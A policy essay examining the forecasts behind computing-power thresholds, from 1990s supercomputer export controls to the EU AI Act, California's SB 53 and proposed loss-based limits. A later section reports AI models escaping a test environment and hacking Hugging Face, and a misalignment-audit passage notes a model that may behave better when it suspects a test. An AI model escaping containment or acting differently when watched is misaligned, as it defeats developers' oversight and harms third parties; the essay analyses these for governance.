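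These sales figures support the study's view that fast computers would spread. They do not show that China or Russia could get a 7,000 MTOPS machine despite the controls, which is what the second forecast was about. A Bureau of Export Administration press release said the study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The study's forecast for that year was nearly four times higher, so the 2,000 MTOPS threshold was an easier test of its accuracy.

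In 1998, GAO concluded instead that third-tier countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. It found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and that Japan and Germany had similar export controls. It also found that China's best confirmed computer ran at about 2,500 MTOPS, and India's and Russia's at no more than about 2,000.

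The two sides were partly answering different questions. GAO asked whether foreign companies would supply the machines if American ones did not, while Reinsch asked whether adversaries could get them by any route, including buying second-hand American machines that nobody could track. The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Cochran, pointed out that if American companies made most of these computers, the computers would be widely available abroad only if the United States chose not to control them. Officials who relax a control because they expect wide availability can therefore help bring that availability about.

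There was little direct evidence about smuggling or illegal upgrades. Government agencies gave GAO no evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American computers beyond the legal limit. Seventeen American computers had illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, so the controls sometimes failed, but a few known cases are not enough to estimate how often.

### How officials justified the increases

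GAO mainly criticized the reasoning behind the limits. It said that the Stanford study lacked data to show that computers were uncontrollable and had not estimated the cost of controlling them. The study was also vague about how many machines were too many to track, giving estimates from 200 to several thousand. Officials could not explain why they had chosen a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when, according to their main source, computers twice as fast were already uncontrollable.

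GAO also found that the government had not assessed how countries of concern would use faster computers. The government had examined the second forecast but not the first. Reinsch agreed that officials had asked what was controllable before they asked about national security, and he defended that order. He said that people could design nuclear weapons on an office computer, so selling office computers did harm security, but there was little anyone could do about it.

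In 1997, after the first of these increases, Congress passed a law that required the President to justify any later ones. According to GAO, the justification had to cover the availability of the newly freed computers, their possible military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. The law made officials state both forecasts, but it did not ensure that the forecasts were supported. GAO testified in 2000 that it could not assess the 1999 increase because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the President's report on the January 2001 increase did not address all the significant military uses.

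The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 came with a forecast. According to the IT World Canada article *GAO*, the administration told Congress that large numbers of fast computers would reach the market in early 2002, mainly machines that could hold 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO again found the increase inadequately justified. None of this shows that the limits were too high. GAO told the Senate in 1998 that it had examined whether the government had good grounds for the limit it chose, not what the right limit was.

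### Why clusters broke the measure

Each MTOPS limit applied to a single computer, but buyers could connect many ordinary computers into a cluster and divide a problem among them. They needed only workstations, standard network equipment and free software, none of which the government could realistically control. In 1995 there was no approved way to calculate a cluster's rating.

A cluster was a good substitute for a supercomputer when each machine needed little information from the others, as when testing many possible keys to a code. It did badly at tasks such as weather prediction, where the parts of the calculation constantly affect one another and a slow network delays them all. Goodman and colleagues cited a simulation in which 256 workstations outperformed a 16-processor Cray supercomputer at tracing chemicals in the air over Los Angeles, but only with a very fast network and special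 software.

Because of these weaknesses, the study did not count clusters when it estimated what computing power adversaries could already get. Yet it found that clusters could handle about two-thirds of the military research and testing programmes it examined, at least adequately. For those programmes, a limit on single machines did not cap the computing power an adversary could use. Clusters weakened the controls on computers for aircraft and ships much less, because those computers had to be small and rugged.

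Even among single machines, two with the same MTOPS rating could differ greatly in memory or in how fast their processors exchanged data, so one might be able to do a military task that the other could not.

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, a measure that exporting countries had negotiated in 2005. The formula multiplies the number of floating-point operations each processor can do per second by a weight, then adds the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others.

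Suppose a computer has 1,000 ordinary processors, each doing four operations per tick at two billion ticks a second. Its unweighted speed is 8 trillion operations a second. Ordinary processors have a weight of 0.3, so its adjusted speed is 2.4 weighted teraflops. With vector processors of the same speed, which have a weight of 0.9, it would score 7.2. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers*, the President told Congress that the new formula was better at distinguishing special-order supercomputers from readily available machines. The weights therefore brought the measure closer to the second forecast, about what adversaries could get elsewhere. But the score was still a theoretical hardware speed, and better algorithms could reduce the speed a military task needed.

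### What carries over to AI thresholds

Like the MTOPS limits, AI training thresholds are fixed numbers in a field where hardware and algorithms improve quickly. The export controls show that such a number can go out of date within a year or two, and that officials may keep it long after their own evidence shows it has failed. Raising a threshold also doesn't mean that everything below it is safe, since the government stopped restricting computers it knew were useful for weapons when it no longer thought it could control them.

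The export limits, however, were meant to keep hardware away from foreign buyers, so their effectiveness depended on whether those buyers could get it elsewhere. Laws such as SB 53 place duties on the developer that trains a model. A developer cannot escape these duties by buying a second-hand computer, because operations on any machine count toward the compute threshold. Hardware availability therefore matters less for these laws, and how closely the threshold tracks danger matters more.

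That link is also harder to study for AI. Goodman and colleagues could ask American engineers how much computing power a military task needed because the engineers were already doing it. Nobody can yet ask the same about most of the disasters that AI laws are meant to prevent.

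## What training-compute thresholds predict

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, so lawmakers have set their thresholds near the size of the largest training runs. These thresholds still imply forecasts about when the first model will cross them, how many models and companies they will cover, and whether the models below them will stay fairly harmless.

### The thresholds and the reasons for them

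| Rule | Threshold (training operations) | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, notice to the European Commission within two weeks, extra safety duties | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Release and incident reports, plus a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
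| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Similar duties, with the same revenue test | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU AI Act uses a fixed compute threshold as a proxy for a standard that changes as the most advanced models improve. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. A developer can rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to decide which models count as general-purpose.

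The executive order's compute threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general one. Its drafters apparently expected that training on biological sequences, such as strings of DNA, could make a model dangerous with far less computation. Illinois's 2026 law is similar to California's and New York's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

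The reasons given for these thresholds concern which models are at the frontier more than which models are dangerous. A recital to the EU Act calls training compute one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities, but doesn't estimate how much compute a dangerous model needs. SB 53's author cited how much companies above the threshold were spending. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10^26 as larger than any training run up to that time and said the threshold was meant to rise so that it would affect only a small number of systems.

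### When the first model would cross

Suppose the largest training run uses C0 operations and the record grows by a factor g each year. It reaches a threshold T after

t = ln(T/C0) / ln(g) years.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was trained with about 2×10^25 FLOP. If the record for training compute grew by a factor of 4.5 each year, it would reach 10^26 FLOP after ln(5)/ln(4.5) ≈ 1.07 years (about 13 months), in April 2024. That is roughly six months after President Biden signed the executive order.

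*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3 as the first model estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. It came out in February 2025, about ten months later than the calculation suggests. However, Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6×10^26 FLOP, and at a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, the record would not have reached that size until April 2025, after Grok-3 came out. The growth rate was therefore about right, and even slightly low. The threshold was crossed late because developers increase training compute in a few large jumps, so months can pass between the date the trend reaches a threshold and the release of a model that exceeds it.

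The choice of growth rate matters little over such a short distance. Epoch AI estimates growth of about five times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, and the predicted dates at those two limits are only about three months apart. An error in C0 matters more. If GPT-4 had used half the estimated computation, the predicted date would be more than five months later.

Only the executive order's general threshold, set at 10^26 in 2023, was adopted before any model had crossed it, so it gave the federal government some advance notice. GPT-4 had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 before the EU adopted its Act, and Grok-3 had passed 10^26 seven months before California adopted that threshold in SB 53.

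The trend has been a worse guide since then. Growth of 4.5 times a year from Grok-3 would have taken the record past 10^27 around August 2025. Yet an Epoch AI summary that links to data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4, at about 5×10^26, as the largest known run. Developers may have undisclosed larger runs. One reason for a real slowdown would be competing demand for chips. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI researcher estimated that a 10^27 run would occupy at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 and also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

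### How many models and companies

A threshold meant for the frontier works as intended only if regulators can handle the number of models above it. In 2024, Belfield expected that regulators could focus on five to ten of the largest companies, and that only a few of these could do frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. That suggests at most about 20 models a year.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would use more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A model is notable if it is highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, historically significant or better than its predecessors. The researchers first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. They then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum as it had been since 2010, adjusted for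 how many models they expected near the top, and sampled from this distribution to count the models above each threshold.

| Scenario | Cost of largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Total above 10^26 by 2027 | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
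| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the number of models above 10^26 rises from 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later. That is about 20 new models in a year, which fits Belfield's forecast of narrow coverage. Between 2028 and 2030, the total rises from 80 to 235, or nearly 80 new models a year, which is too many to fit the forecast. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover only about 11 new models in 2030. The forecast therefore holds for a few years if the threshold stays at 10^26, and for longer only if the threshold rises with the largest run.

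These projections count a base model and its later versions as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built from it, count once. A law that treated each version as a new model could cover many more. The projections assume that the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing by a factor of about 4.6 a year in the median case. The apparent slowdown since Grok-3 makes the lower counts more likely, as does Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26.

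By mid-2025, developers outside the leading laboratories had also trained models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI identified 33 such models, and Rijo, who still relied on that count in October 2026, says they came from 12 developers. They include Inflection-2, which its developer announced in 2023 with almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. Few people would have ranked it among the most advanced models by 2025, so the presumption based on the threshold covered models that the underlying definition would probably exclude.

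The list also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check compliance, so regulators have to rely on what developers report. Epoch AI rated its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models and as speculative for ten, and it could not rule out that 22 others belonged on the list. When developers published too little information, the researchers inferred training compute from benchmark scores. On models whose true figure they knew, this method was wrong by an average factor of 2.2, enough to put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

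### What a fixed number protects against

The most important forecast is that models below the threshold will stay fairly harmless. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, an ability that needed C FLOP needs C/a^t after t years. With a = 3, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP needs about 3.7×10^24 three years later. A developer who still trains with just under 10^26 FLOP can then build a model that would originally have taken about 2.7×10^27. A fixed threshold therefore exempts more capable models every year.

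The forecast depends on *a*, and researchers' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten. An influential 2024 study found that the compute needed to reach the same performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. More recent estimates are mostly higher, with wider margins of error.

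In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how much the score rises with computation alone, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average slope, k, was 0.168. Among frontier models, the score also rose by about 0.297 a year for reasons other than extra computation. The computation needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

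This estimate is fragile because it involves dividing by k. If extra computation raises the score only a little, better algorithms must account for most of the progress, and the estimate of a becomes very large. Ho and colleagues had suitable data for only three families of models, which gave yearly factors of about four, five and 20. Their full range ran from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

MIRI's study estimated how fast the minimum training compute needed for a given ability falls, which is more relevant to setting a threshold. For models from 2023 to 2025, it found that this compute fell by a factor of between 16 and 60 a year, depending on how it combined the trends for different levels of ability. But each trend line may rest on only a few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that this approach is noisy enough to occasionally produce absurd results,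 including a factor of 30,000 a year. Its own best guess, in February 2026, was a factor of ten a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor was between two and 50.

The next table shows what different rates would mean for a threshold of 10^26.

| Yearly factor a | Compute needed after three years for what first took 10^26 | Time until an ability that first took 10^27 needs only 10^26 | Where the rate comes from |
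|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3×10^25 | 40 months | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 25 months | 2024 study of earlier models |
| 6 | 4.6×10^23 | 15 months | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues |
| 10 | 1.0×10^23 | 12 months | Best guess of Epoch AI |
| 60 | 4.6×10^20 | 7 months | Highest estimate of MIRI |

If dangerous models needed 10^27 operations at the start and that requirement fell by a factor of 1.6 a year, SB 53's threshold of 10^26 would last five years. All these rates are faster, so the threshold would last less time. But it is hard to believe that the highest rate could continue, because after three years it would let a developer reproduce a 10^26 model with less than a quarter of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019.

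Past rates may also overstate how quickly a threshold weakens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement came from larger training runs, because some innovations help more at greater scale. In one comparison, as described by Epoch AI, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3×10^16. So the measured gain over the older design grew as runs got larger, and would have done so even if nobody had invented anything new. Only new methods weaken a threshold, because using an existing method on a larger run does not reduce the computation that a fixed ability requires. The evidence for the paper's argument is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolated them to 10^23.

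The threshold could weaken faster than these estimates imply, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, but they matter to regulators because a distilled model may fall below the threshold while keeping most of the ability that worried the legislature.

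Models can also become more capable after training by computing for longer before they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither the EU's threshold nor the executive order's imposed any duties related to that computation.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency still differed by an order of magnitude in October 2026, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Most of them also rely on general benchmarks. Nobody has measured algorithmic efficiency for the skills that would make a model dangerous, such as helping with a biological weapon, and the compute they require may fall at a different rate.

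### Why the threshold needs to move both ways

The forecasts about coverage and danger require moving the threshold in opposite directions. It has to rise by a factor of g each year to keep covering only the frontier, but fall by a factor of a each year to keep covering a fixed level of ability. With g = 5 and a = 3, a threshold that started at 10^26 would have to be 2.5×10^27 after two years for the first purpose and 1.1×10^25 for the second, a 225-fold difference.

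Proposals to update thresholds differ depending on what the thresholds are meant to do. Belfield expected thresholds to rise. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a threshold must fall once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. It adds that if algorithms keep improving, developers could eventually train such models on computers too small for governments to monitor, and then no compute threshold would work.

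A fixed training-compute threshold gradually gets worse at both identifying frontier models and catching dangerous ones. Over time, it covers more models that are no longer at the frontier, while the models just below it become more capable. One number can reasonably serve both purposes for a while if everything at the frontier is potentially dangerous and everything far behind it is safe. That was easier to believe in 2023, when almost nobody had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP.

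### Revenue as a forecast

California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. This limit protects the public only if smaller companies rarely train dangerous models. The EU's presumption applies regardless of revenue.

The cost of training is the main reason to believe the forecast. Belfield argued in 2024 that frontier runs would soon cost billions of dollars, which academic groups, open-source projects and start-ups could not afford. He also named developments that would undermine his argument, including significantly better algorithms and ways to spread training across many sites.

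However, a training run of a fixed size gets cheaper over time. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, a fifth of the revenue limit. Epoch AI projects that the computation a dollar buys will grow about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same run would cost about $27 million after five years, or roughly 5% of the limit. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a young company can spend, because investors may give it billions before it has much revenue.

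The revenue test relies on a forecast that only rich companies can train models above 10^26. If the forecast is right, the test exempts nobody who trains such a model, and the laws would work equally well without it. If smaller companies can train them too, the test exempts those companies and makes the laws less protective. Since the test doesn't improve safety in either case, the case for it has to rest on sparing small companies paperwork.

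### A first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds usually accept that the measure is crude. The alternative is to regulate capabilities directly, but as Belfield points out, developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. By then someone may have stolen the model or used it to cause harm. Developers can estimate the size of a training run in advance, so a government can ask for a risk assessment before the run starts. A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry, and for the few companies above it, compliance costs little compared with training.

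Critics think the link between training compute and risk is too weak to support thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The paper lists distillation and fine-tuning among the gaps. Fine-tuning can change what a model does but typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

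One reply is that the threshold was meant only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. This makes the implicit forecast much weaker, because later tests can clear harmless models above the threshold. Nearly all dangerous models must still be above it, because nobody will examine the rest. A good filter should therefore be set low, even if it flags many harmless models.

The EU's rule fits this description fairly well. The best models already exceeded its threshold when the EU adopted it, developers can contest a model's classification, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. SB 53 fits less well. Its threshold is ten times higher, and the law has no other way to apply its safety duties to a dangerous model below it. Even above the threshold, only companies with revenue over $500 million must assess catastrophic risk.

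## How capability and training compute came apart in 2025 and 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate how much computation the company's models need. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used much less. These totals include reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's measure was roughly the same as the law's.

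Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, so its strongest ones may still be above the threshold. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with higher totals for the Mythos and Fable models. He adds that the margin could be small, guessing that Fable 5 took 3×10^26 operations and that methods discovered since then are three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match Fable 5 with 10^26 operations.

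Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further on the same day. According to 凤凰网, he wrote that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it put no limits on its own research. If he is right, the number of models above the threshold will be a poor guide to how many are at the frontier. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it has been asking for a lower threshold since June 2026.

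### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these events triggered California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), and the public learned of the first because OpenAI chose to reveal it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

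That reporting threshold is separate from the compute threshold. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the act defines in four ways.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | How the July hack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or injury | The models broke into another company, and a break-in of that kind does not normally injure anyone |
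| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm; the act reserves the term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event | Nothing suggests harm on this scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of two models, apparently without injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | The nearest match, but it requires deception of OpenAI as well as an escape |

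The definition of an incident was therefore enough to exclude the hack. Even if California had lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 operations or abolished it, OpenAI would have had no duty to report. The models' training compute is not public. If it was below 10^26 operations, the threshold also excluded the hack, because all four definitions of an incident apply only to frontier models. In that case, a wider definition alone would not have required OpenAI to report.

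The hack is therefore weak evidence about the forecast on compute. But within a year it disproved another forecast in the act, that the first serious warnings would involve injuries, enormous damage or a model plainly deceiving its developer.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked in August for amendments. It wants the act to cover frontier models while developers are still training or evaluating them, and to require monitoring for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would have covered the July hack if the models were large enough. But they are suited to incidents like that one, and a model that escaped and copied itself to a rented server without touching anyone's confidential data might again fall outside the definition.

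Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's outlet that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill counted a model acting on its own, rather than at a user's request, as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It might have covered the escape without requiring an injury, but only if the model was above the same 10^26 threshold.

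### False forecasts and failed rules

A rule can do some good even if the forecast it depends on is false. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, SB 53 requires it to have a safety framework, and some of the work done under that framework may also protect its smaller models. For example, a company that secures its largest model against theft will probably keep its other models on the same systems.

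The benefit is partly luck, because the act does not require the framework to cover smaller models. An established company that crossed the threshold once remains a frontier developer, but a new company that follows Kaplan's path and never crosses it would have no duties under the act.

*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, presents the bill as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The gaps matter much less for that purpose than they would if the act were meant to protect the public from every dangerous model.

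In the July hack, by contrast, the compute forecast may have held, but the rule still failed. OpenAI was the kind of company the legislature had in mind, yet the act produced no report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policies. By that standard, missing the hack was a more serious failure than missing a few models, because the hack was the sort of evidence the act exists to collect. The paper also recommends making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. California announced its next steps on mandatory standards a week later (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

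### Why a training run now goes further

Lawmakers had some warning that the link between compute and capability was weakening. In January 2025, eight months before California adopted its threshold, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that companies were turning to other methods just as new laws assumed that more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs. Four changes since then explain most of the gap, though nobody has measured how much each contributed to Anthropic's results.

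**Better data and algorithms.** Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the best public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less computation than in 2019 for the same performance, or 1.9 times less each year. That is slower than most estimates for frontier models, perhaps because leading companies have private data and some methods work better in larger runs.

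*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates the second possibility with invented numbers. In its example, one design saves about 10% of the computation at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Such gains are less worrying for a regulator concerned about very small models, but models trained with just under 10^26 FLOP remain a concern because runs of that size are large enough to benefit from nearly all of these gains.

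**Reinforcement learning**, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, can greatly improve its reasoning without improving its predictions of text. The next table uses figures that Kaplan published, as reported by 凤凰网. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A lower pretraining loss means that the model predicts text better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
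|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started to emphasise reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This timing is weak evidence that the shift in emphasis caused the faster progress, and the comparison between o1 and GPT-4o is more persuasive.

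Reinforcement learning changes how capable a model becomes from a given number of training operations. Two developers could each train a model with 5×10^25 operations, and the models could differ widely in ability because one developer used more of those operations for reinforcement learning.

Developers can improve a model's results without further training by using more computation per answer. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct solution. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Repeated attempts work best on problems with answers that are easy to check, such as software that either runs or does not.

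*Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of an ability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but might need only 10^24 if it can sample and reason at length. That reduction would put the model below every threshold in force, including the EU's. The study found that Britain's non-binding code of practice for frontier AI, the EU AI Act and the revoked executive order all attach no duties to inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. It did not examine SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but California's definition also excludes inference, so a developer can use a hundred times more computation per answer without bringing a model closer to the threshold.

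**Training on a stronger model's outputs.** Epoch AI cites an early example of distillation in which the smaller model needed 3% of the larger one's training compute. At that ratio, distilling a model trained with 5×10^26 operations would take 1.5×10^25, which is above the EU's threshold and far below California's. Under a recital to the EU Act, the computation used to generate synthetic training data also counts, but this is usually much less than the computation used to train the model that generated the data.

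These changes have weakened the link between compute and capability but not eliminated it. Companies still need large amounts of compute to run experiments, generate data and train the strong models that smaller ones learn from. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. But the size of any single training run has become a poor guide to capability.

### A lower threshold for large developers

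Anthropic proposes lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. This assumes that no dangerous model will need less than that until lawmakers next change the number. The tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress if the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, but only one year at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. The new threshold might not cover all of Anthropic's current models, since McCandlish did not say how far below 10^26 they were.

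David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the proposed 10^25 threshold on November 30. He said it is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that the rule would burden smaller and independent developers of less capable models, while richer companies could easily absorb the cost.

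His objection also contains a forecast that models well below 10^27 are not at the frontier. McCandlish's disclosure four days later contradicts this for at least some models. The concern about small firms is stronger, but it depends on how lawmakers draft the rule. A revenue limit like California's would exempt most small firms, but it would again rely on the forecast that they will not build dangerous models.

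### Limits on pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed instead that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

To calculate the loss, a developer runs the model on text that it did not train on. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next, and the penalty is −ln(p). A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. The loss is the average penalty. Perplexity, the term Pachocki uses, is e raised to the loss, so either number can be calculated from the other.

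Unlike a count of operations, loss improves when developers find better algorithms or data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure but prefers it to compute for this reason. Pachocki also argues that loss summarises broad ability in one number, keeps improving after models have mastered ordinary benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

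The implicit forecast is that a model whose loss stays above the agreed limit cannot become dangerous through later training. The OpenAI models in the table fit this forecast poorly, because a limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then design stronger systems despite the limit.

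In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital. In 2024, by contrast, capability had risen with almost no change in loss. A fixed limit on loss would therefore have been too loose in 2024 and possibly too strict in 2026.

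Kaplan agrees that loss is a useful research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds to a model's capability. Another is that developers could make their loss look worse, for example by changing how they end pretraining, and lose almost nothing by it, because customers do not pay for a low loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a subtler change in training was an evasion or a real improvement.

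Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit would push companies towards small pretrained models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic scored four recent Claude models for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This is weak evidence for Kaplan's view, because there are only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may simply have behaved better when it suspected one. Kaplan concedes that better pretraining has its own danger, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor.

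The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki acknowledged that loss misses progress outside pretraining and proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but they warn that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. Someone could steal those algorithms, or a company could use them all at once after leaving the agreement.

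### Regulating companies or testing models

Lawmakers could instead attach duties to a company and apply them to all its models. Suppose a company uses 10^27 operations a year on experiments and synthetic data, but only 5×10^25 on the model it finally releases. A threshold for single training runs would miss this company, but one based on its total computing or research spending would cover it. This approach fits Kaplan's view that compute still matters for research as a whole. It relies on the forecast that dangerous models will come from companies officials can identify in advance by their size. Leaked algorithms and distillation could make that forecast wrong, because they let a small company benefit from a large one's spending.

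Company-based duties would also have applied to OpenAI's test models in July 2026, regardless of the models' size. They would not have required a report of the hack unless the definition of an incident had also changed.

The most direct replacement is to test what models can do. Anthropic proposes tracking combined capability scores after all training is complete, along with each model's ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far humans remain involved in it. Kaplan argues that these scores are harder to manipulate than loss, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. That argument is weaker for unreleased models, because customers never see them.

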